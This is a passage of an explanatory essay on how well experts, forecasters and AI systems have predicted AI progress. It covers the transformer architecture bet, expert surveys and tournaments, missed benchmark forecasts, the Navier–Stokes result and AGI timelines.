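Rush and Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, recorded a longer-range forecast as a bet. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most NLP benchmarks at the start of 2027, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market that tracks the bet. Rush took the other side because of S4, an early state-space model that was doing well on some tasks. Its main developer, Albert Gu, had worked in a lab with a fairly small budget, and Rush wanted to believe that such a lab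 could still invent something radically new.

By October 2022 Rush already expected to lose the wager, mostly for reasons unrelated to the merits of the designs. Rush told Potts that teams training very large models have to plan years ahead and collect the computing power, so they avoid big changes. Chip makers then build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes every rival look worse. A better architecture might therefore exist and still not win. Rush said the wager was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

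Forecasters came to share this view. Traders on Manifold put Frankle's chances at 56% at one point and 64% later. On Metaculus, where will_aldred and elifland posted a nearly identical question, the combined forecast rose from 72% to 90%, and then to 98% with 19 people forecasting. One trader who had bet against the transformer sold their position, arguing that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

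The transformer has kept its lead on similar questions. On Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), 65 forecasters gave a 90% chance that the answer would be yes in December 2025. Manifold's *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer*, with a deadline at the end of 2024, resolved to no. These were good forecasts, but they took little skill. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted every January since 2019 that the leading design would still lead a year later, and would have been right every time. Forecasters would have shown more skill by predicting what would change within the leading design.

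In ordinary attention, the model compares each word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. The model also has to store keys and values for all the text it has processed. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on the transformer's possible successors, puts this storage at roughly 320 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of a million tokens (words or parts of words). Engineers have therefore looked for layers that keep a fixed-size summary of the text instead.

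Kimi Delta Attention is one of these. At each word, the layer lets part of its summary fade, looks up what the summary already holds for that word's key, and corrects the entry if the new value differs. The amount of computation per word stays the same however long the text is. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot used this layer in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A diagram in the Kimi announcement appears to show three such layers for each layer of full attention. Other developers have taken up the idea. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) reports a similar proportion, 34 layers out of 45, in GLM-5.3-Flash, a model whose design shows Kimi's influence.

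Hybrids of this kind keep some full attention because it is very good at recall. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) reported that an attention model with 70 million parameters beat an attention-free model twenty times its size at retrieving something mentioned earlier in the text. Recurrent layers should in theory be better at keeping track of a changing situation, and *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) notes that hybrids can outperform pure transformers. Ai2, a research institute that built a hybrid to compare with its own transformer, found that the hybrid did better on words that carry meaning and on words that require keeping track of context, such as pronouns. The advantage almost disappeared where the next words repeated an earlier passage.

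Whether a model like K3 counts as "Transformer-like" depends on a definition that the wager leaves open. K3 would qualify under the rule in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which requires attention layers to do most of the combining of information across the text and counts linear attention, the family to which Kimi's layer belongs, as attention. But Kimi's layer also reads text in order and updates a running state, as a recurrent network does. Someone who classes it as recurrent would say that about three quarters of K3's layers are not attention. In a simpler case, Rush reportedly ruled that a model divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each word, still counts if the parts are transformers. Rush told Potts that the two of them would have to talk about models that generate text by diffusion.

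In early December 2026, with less than a month to go, Frankle is very likely to win. By Moonshot's own account, K3 trailed the best closed models when it came out. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网, describes the transformer as the foundation of GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other mainstream model. The developers of these models don't publish the full designs, so some may also be hybrids. Even then, Rush could win only by persuading Frankle that a model with attention layers is not like a transformer.

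Rush's technical hunch has held up better than the bet. Large models now use relatives of S4, alongside attention, for much of their computation. Some of this was also predictable in the short term. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot had released the year before. Only one component was new. An engineer who read about Kimi Linear in 2025 could have predicted most of K3's components months ahead, but not whether Moonshot would risk building a model nearly sixty times larger.

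### Will current methods be enough?

A larger dispute is whether AI needs a new method at all. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

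The survey result is a weak forecast of which method will win because it rejects one candidate without naming another, leaving nearly all the probability on unspecified alternatives. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether OpenAI's first reasoning model, released six months earlier, was more scaling or something new.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, is one of the few prominent sceptics to name a successor. He wants machines to learn a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. In the design he proposed in 2022, a network takes in part of a scene and predicts an abstract summary of the rest. Because it doesn't predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To act, the system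 would test plans in the simulation and choose the one with the best result.

LeCun argues that text is the wrong source of training data, partly by comparing language models with children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two megabytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. A large language model is trained on about as much text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, yet the child understands the physical world far better. A defender of language models can reply that developers now train them on images and video too, and that the comparison shows that children learn efficiently but doesn't establish what machines can't learn.

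LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If a model has a chance *e* of going irretrievably wrong at each word, an answer of *n* words is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a thousand-word answer is right 37% of the time and a ten-thousand-word answer almost never. The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake, and reasoning models often notice an error and go back. Kimi reports that in tests for the K3 announcement, several models worked alone for up to 24 hours to speed up code for graphics chips, measuring and rewriting it as they went. Such long sessions would be useless if small mistakes were always fatal. LeCun's objection is stronger where the model has no way to detect that it has gone wrong, as in many tasks in the physical world.

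Some of LeCun's predictions are specific enough to score. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central component of an AI system. That prediction has three years left, and so far it looks doubtful.

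The case for scaling rests mostly on its track record. In the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding roughly another threefold. Aschenbrenner also counted gains from "unhobbling", or removing avoidable handicaps, for example by letting a model reason before it answers. Critics had repeatedly named things that language models would never do, and larger models had then done them. Since the trend showed no sign of stalling, Aschenbrenner saw no reason to expect it to stall before AGI.

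This argument depends on a steady supply of algorithmic improvements, some of which a LeCun supporter would call new architecture. Kimi credits K3's new layers, together with changes to training and data, with a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2, which Moonshot had released a year earlier. That is slightly less than the threefold a year that Aschenbrenner attributed to better algorithms. So K3 replaced most of its attention layers and delivered about one ordinary year of progress. This result is consistent with both the scaling camp's view that the trend is continuing and the architecture camp's view that the trend depends on new designs.

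Some people with inside knowledge have chosen to work on new designs. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI, 虎嗅网 reports. Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, had long believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He now thinks that it has not led to AGI and is working on the next architecture, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Both men are well informed and gave something up to make these choices, so the choices are better evidence than a survey answer. Yet a company that expected current methods to suffice would also want Shazeer, because a cheaper design would get more out of every planned training run.

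Models descended from the transformer kept getting better at long, difficult work in 2026, which favours the scaling camp on that point. The results don't show whether such models can do everything that people can, and experts still disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, even when they agree on definitions. When informed people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them will be wrong whichever answer is correct.

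### People who backed computing power early

A few people got something important right long before most of their colleagues, and anyone who claims that experts only guess has to account for them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in the 1970s that AI was failing mainly for lack of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that hardware equal to the human brain would be available in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In a later version of the estimate, he calculated that copying what the retina does would take about a billion computer instructions a second, then multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina. Today's graphics processors can reach the resulting figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, although their operations are not quite the same unit. But Moravec expected machine intelligence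 to develop through robots, which would progress from the level of a lizard to that of a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. Instead, AI systems could write essays and prove theorems when household robots still could not do laundry well.

In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds that human-level AI would exist by 2028. He based the forecast on the growth of computing power and data. He predicted only a date, so the forecast could come true whichever method produced human-level AI first.

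Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a bolder claim about method in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which many researchers regarded as an expensive curiosity. Gwern argued that larger networks of the same general kind, with more data and computing power, would keep acquiring new abilities without any fundamental new idea, and that most of the field was ignoring the evidence. This proved largely correct over the next few years. But the main evidence had already appeared when Gwern wrote, so the essay was more an impressive interpretation of a result than a prediction of a breakthrough.

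These successes could be the result of guesswork, so we need to know how many people made predictions to judge how much they prove. Suppose that 200 people publicly declared between 1975 and 2010 what AI most needed, and that each picked at random from ten answers, such as logic, evolution, robot bodies or computing power. About twenty would have picked computing power, and we would now admire their essays even though they had only guessed.

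A fair count of forecasts would have to include Moravec's and the opposite ones made by equally serious people. In 1982 the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build highly parallel computers that would reason with logical rules. Parallel hardware did come to matter, but not for running that kind of program. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand as a vast set of statements, and he defended the approach for decades.

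The early believers in computing power were partly lucky, but they also had a reason that they could state in advance. Computing was getting steadily cheaper, so methods that could use more of it would improve every year, while methods that depended on programmers' knowledge would improve only as fast as people could write it down. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton concluded from the history of chess, Go, speech and vision that general methods that exploit computation, by searching or by learning, beat methods that build in human knowledge. Much of that was hindsight by 2019, but the rule would have helped a forecaster in 1990 to prefer neural networks to Cyc.

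The rule helps much less in choosing between two methods that both learn from data and run well on modern chips, such as S4 and the transformer in 2022. Even Sutton and the scaling camp apply it differently. Supporters of large language models often cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as their founding text. But in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that these models mostly imitate what people have written, lack goals of their own and do not learn from experience. He expected systems that do learn from experience to overtake them.

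## How accurate have experts been about when AI would reach a given ability?

Predictions of when AI will reach a given ability are easier to score than predictions about methods, because they usually include a date. Many of the dates predicted in AI's early decades passed long ago. Since 2022, forecasters have also answered hundreds of precise questions, some of which now have known outcomes.

The standard warning about expert forecasts comes from research on politics. Between the mid-1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert was roughly as accurate as random guessing among the possible outcomes, and less accurate than simple rules such as extending the recent trend. Specialists were barely more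 accurate than well-read outsiders, even on their own subject. Their accuracy was highest for the near future and fell towards chance three to five years out.

The early history of AI seems to confirm the warning. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", a passage that became famous through a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original predictions for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate how bold this one was. Simon added that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as those involving rough surroundings or face-to-face dealings with others. That softens his forecast about jobs, but his technical claim was still far too early.

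Muehlhauser also found that Marvin Minsky may never have made a notorious prediction attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. Computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were more cautious. Of the 67 British and American respondents, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Roughly three quarters were right that it would take more than 20 years.

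### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was for several years the main evidence that AI experts could not predict dates. It used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year. They concluded that the experts contradicted each other, that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and that the most common prediction put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

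The comparison with non-experts was based on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, noticed that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column described how a person had arrived at a date. The label applied to experts who gave no reasons beyond their own intuition and to non-experts who relied on experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a list of experts. It was attached to 62 predictions, the same number the paper had counted as expert predictions and compared with 33 others. Experts who gave an argument could therefore be counted as non-experts, and several people, including Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

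Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what each person did for a living:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, but this doesn't show that any of them is skilled at forecasting. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have led to their expertise. The sample is also smaller than it looks. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of this kind came from three sources: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and people one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012.

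Two of the original findings still hold after the correction. The forecasters disagreed widely, and many put AI a couple of decades away no matter when they made the forecast. Someone who always said "in 20 years" would have been wrong in 1965, and their 2010 forecast might turn out to be right even if they had learned nothing in between.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Collections of published predictions favour people with striking views. Surveys reduce this problem by asking the same questions of everyone who has published at certain conferences, although Sarma and colleagues warn that optimists about the field may still be over-represented. In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

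The largest published survey is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three years, each with a probability that AI would reach the milestone by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

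The survey included two questions about human-level AI. One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. Another group forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, regardless of adoption.

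These answers are 69 years apart, yet the questions are nearly the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but suggest some possibilities. Only the task question included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had to consider specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may have reminded them how much a machine would have to do.

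An even smaller change of wording also had a large effect. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers to the task question. Researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median answer of 20. Others, who were asked for the chance within 20 years, gave a median of only 30%, and their median reached 50% at 40 years. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out in a way that depended on the question's wording.

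Adamczewski combined the task and occupation answers and got a median of 2073. The researchers disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving full automation less than a 1% chance of happening by 2048 and another quarter giving it more than a 60% chance. Adamczewski also found that people quote the 2047 figure for tasks far more often than the 2116 figure for occupations, which makes researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than their answers as a whole imply.

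Changes over time are more informative, because Grace and colleagues kept the wording the same. The date for the task question moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and the surveyed researchers evidently took them as a sign that human-level AI was closer. Their forecasts for narrower abilities moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both of those surveys, such as folding laundry, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Either the researchers thought the new systems were a step towards general ability but would do little for individual tasks, which is hard to make sense of, or their distant dates were easier to move.

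Nobody can score these forecasts of human-level AI yet, but AI has already reached one of the milestones in the survey AI Impacts ran again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. It had done so by the time the results came out in September 2026, about 28 years ahead of the median forecast.

### Forecasts that have come due

The best evidence from scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, as well as superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions. Tetlock, whose 2005 book was discouraging about experts, helped to identify the first superforecasters in later tournaments and co-organised this one.

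*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting exercise in which participants gave probabilities, explained them, and then spent four months trying to change each other's minds. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

Four of these were about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

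| What AI did | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred on all four, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate each time. If we treat the Olympiad as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% (lower is better).

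Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical member of the public would have ranked around the third percentile among the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change, or a rule that recent trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still less accurate than the trend rule.

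Experts have not always forecast AI test results so badly. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reviews earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU, and its author became somewhat more hopeful that experts could forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives.

### The expert panel and its missed targets

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel every month. The 339 experts in the early rounds included highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

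One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought AI would reach 90% by then. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The experts were forecasting about five years ahead, and their median forecast was at least three years too late.

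Experts underestimated progress in programming by even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33% almost immediately, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of that year.

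One reader objected that the jump to 33% was less impressive than it looked. The test had only 15 problems at that point, so 33% meant five correct answers. The previous leaders had each solved a different problem, three in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what AI could already do. With so few problems, the score also has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The objection is fair about how much AI had improved in a few weeks, but the experts had forecast 33% for a date still five years away, and a 12-point error can't explain all of that gap.

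The institute misread the panel's most quoted result on general progress. It had described three scenarios for 2030 and reported that the average expert gave the "rapid" one a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, a critic pointed out two errors. The experts only had to consider which scenario would match reality best, not whether everything in it would happen. They were also asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, so the 23% was not a probability.

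A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote in an election may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert could be sure that the world would not see rapid progress by 2030, but predict that 23% of the panel would say it had. Within days, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers can't work out from this how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

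The panel has since raised its forecasts of AI's long-term impact somewhat, but it has continued to underestimate short-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that began on April 20, 2026. One question was about time horizons, meaning the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the time, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of December. On May 8, before the round had closed, the evaluator METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

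### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Todd compared several groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to eighteen.

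The comparison with company leaders is less exact than the others, because they rarely give a probability and often don't define what they are predicting. They also disagree. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI to take perhaps five to ten years. Musk's date was too early by any ordinary reading, since no system could do everything a skilled person could by then. It is too soon to tell whether Hassabis was too cautious.

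Company leaders have an advantage in forecasting because they see their own unreleased models and know how much computing power they have ordered. They also gain from making investors and recruits believe in rapid progress. A leader who always exaggerated would look accurate in a period when AI happened to advance quickly, so we can't tell from 18 months of good forecasts how much of the leaders' success came from knowledge.

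Bold forecasters outside the companies also came fairly close. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, most recently estimated that reality has moved at about three quarters of its pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but AI still often progressed faster than he predicted. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score a year early. His forecasts of time horizons and of how much people would use AI at work were more accurate. His revenue forecast may prove too high. Superforecasters underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

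Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do and how much customers would pay for it. They were better at judging how slowly the whole economy changes, and were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

### Mathematics, 28 years ahead of schedule

The largest known forecasting error is about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for solving each. By 2025 people had solved only one. Forecasters like these problems as milestones because they are famous, hard, and have solutions that are fairly easy to recognise as correct.

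Several groups had given forecasts before 2026:

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers | Even chance by about 2050 |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Even chance by about 2054 |
| Mid-2025 | Expert panel | 60% chance by 2040 |
| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | 5% chance in 2026 |

The researchers and the panel answered slightly different questions. The researchers considered long-standing open problems "such as" a Millennium problem, while the panel also counted cases in which AI substantially helped a human. The panel was also badly divided. A quarter of its experts gave at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Still, almost nobody expected a solution within two years. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One exception was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google,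 who in July 2025 predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes* (Linford, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model produced the proof, and that a computer checked it in the proof language Lean. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) raises troubling questions about OpenAI's methods, but they do not affect whether the proof is correct. Todd writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

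The researchers could have given a median of 2054 and still thought 2026 possible. If they believed that the chance of a solution was the same each year until one came, an even chance within 30 years implies a chance of about 4% in the first 21 months, which is when it happened. A single surprise of that size would not prove that the researchers had judged badly.

The forecast from summer 2026 is harder to excuse. By then AI had nearly mastered FrontierMath, and the forecasters could see how fast it had got there, yet they gave only a 5% chance for the rest of the year. Todd's explanation for his own mistake probably applies to many of them. He had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having the new insights that an open problem requires, but AI crossed it within months. His view was reasonable, since human students often excel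 at exams long before they discover anything.

### Why the errors leaned low

People in the same tournament were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. This suggests that the forecasters underestimated AI because of something particular to AI, rather than a general tendency to underrate technology.

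Todd blames part of his error on assuming that test scores rise in a straight line. When a test is new, scores tend to multiply by a similar factor in each period, so a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 5% one year and 10% the next. Someone who adds five points a year will predict 25% three years later, while someone who doubles the score each year will predict 80%. The doubling has to slow down as scores approach 100%, but by then the straight-line prediction is already far too low.

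This mistake explains the errors on tests such as FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro quite well. It can't explain the errors in forecasts of time horizon, which has no upper limit and which forecasters usually think of as doubling. The experts who predicted that it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 were assuming that it would double about every seven months. That was METR's long-run estimate from 2025, although progress had been faster since 2024.

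The second explanation is that forecasters expected progress to return to the slower trend. In early 2025 they had data from about a year of unusually rapid progress and several years of slower progress. Todd did not know which trend would continue, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. This is good practice in most fields, since an exceptional year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A superforecaster who has spent years predicting elections and wars will have learned to distrust sudden change. This caution is usually justified, but in AI the fast trend continued.

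A third possibility is that there is less bias than it seems, because the missed questions amount to very few independent tests. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament all depended on how fast language models improved. If that one factor decided everything, the chance of all four outcomes was the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% (about 1 in 12) for the experts and 2.3% (about 1 in 43) for the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, the chance would be the product of the four probabilities, about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would be much stronger evidence that the forecasts were badly wrong.

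Judging by the experts' own forecasts, the 2022 results could be ordinary bad luck, but bad luck is a less plausible explanation for the superforecasters' results and for the later errors. Forecasters who had underestimated the speed of progress once could have raised their estimates for every question that depended on it. The Forecasting Research Institute had published evidence of the earlier errors by September 2025, yet its panel still underestimated programming scores that December and time horizons the following April. Unless progress accelerated again each time, many of the forecasters were adjusting their estimates too little.

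Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had noticed his mistakes, and his forecasts improved afterwards. But it's hard to know how large such a correction should be. Someone in 1975 who looked back at Simon's and Good's predictions would have concluded that AI forecasters were always too optimistic, and would have added decades to the next predicted date. The forecasters of 2025 may have been overcorrecting for that history.

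### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, which offers another way to look for the source of the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) covers a continuing test whose questions come from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters, as was the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

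"Statistically indistinguishable" only means that the data were not enough to rule out equal skill. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed set of forecasts from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

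The market questions have a different weakness, because forecasters could see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of ForecastBench's entrants did worse than they would have by repeating that price, and that none reliably did better. This applies to both the superforecasters and the machines.

Open tournaments provide some independent support. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that, as of August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but he was a sceptic a year earlier. He still considers the results closer to exhibition matches than to a strict comparison.

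*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. Leading AI and human forecasters both put the chance of a Millennium Prize Problem being solved in 2026 at 5%. Some of the experts Alexander consulted saw no problem with the forecasting method.

AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, which makes human pride or a fear of seeming gullible less likely to be the main cause. A more likely cause is the reliance on historical base rates that people and AI systems share. De Neufville thinks the great strength of AI forecasters is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed base rates. But if the historical record comes mostly from a period of slower progress, studying it more thoroughly will not correct the underestimate. The systems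 also learned from text written by people who were underestimating AI, so their agreement with human forecasters is not fully independent evidence.

### Still decades apart

Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will match human abilities in general. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates are close to the 2047 that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 and the 2040–2050 that Müller and Bostrom found years earlier, although the definitions differ. The median expert was also very unsure of the date, giving a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065.

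Leaders of AI companies have predicted much earlier dates, and *Introducing LEAP* lists some of them. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

Definitions may explain part of the gap. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. Altman's statement included no such test. The panel also answered about four months before the Navier–Stokes proof, and some members may since have moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

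## How can the chance of a jump be estimated when its cause is unknown?

The experts in these surveys and tournaments had to imagine how AI would progress. A forecaster can instead count how often comparable jumps have happened before, much as an insurer prices fire cover without knowing what will start the next fire. But the forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable and when to start the count, and those decisions can change the estimate a great deal.

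### Jumps in the history of technology

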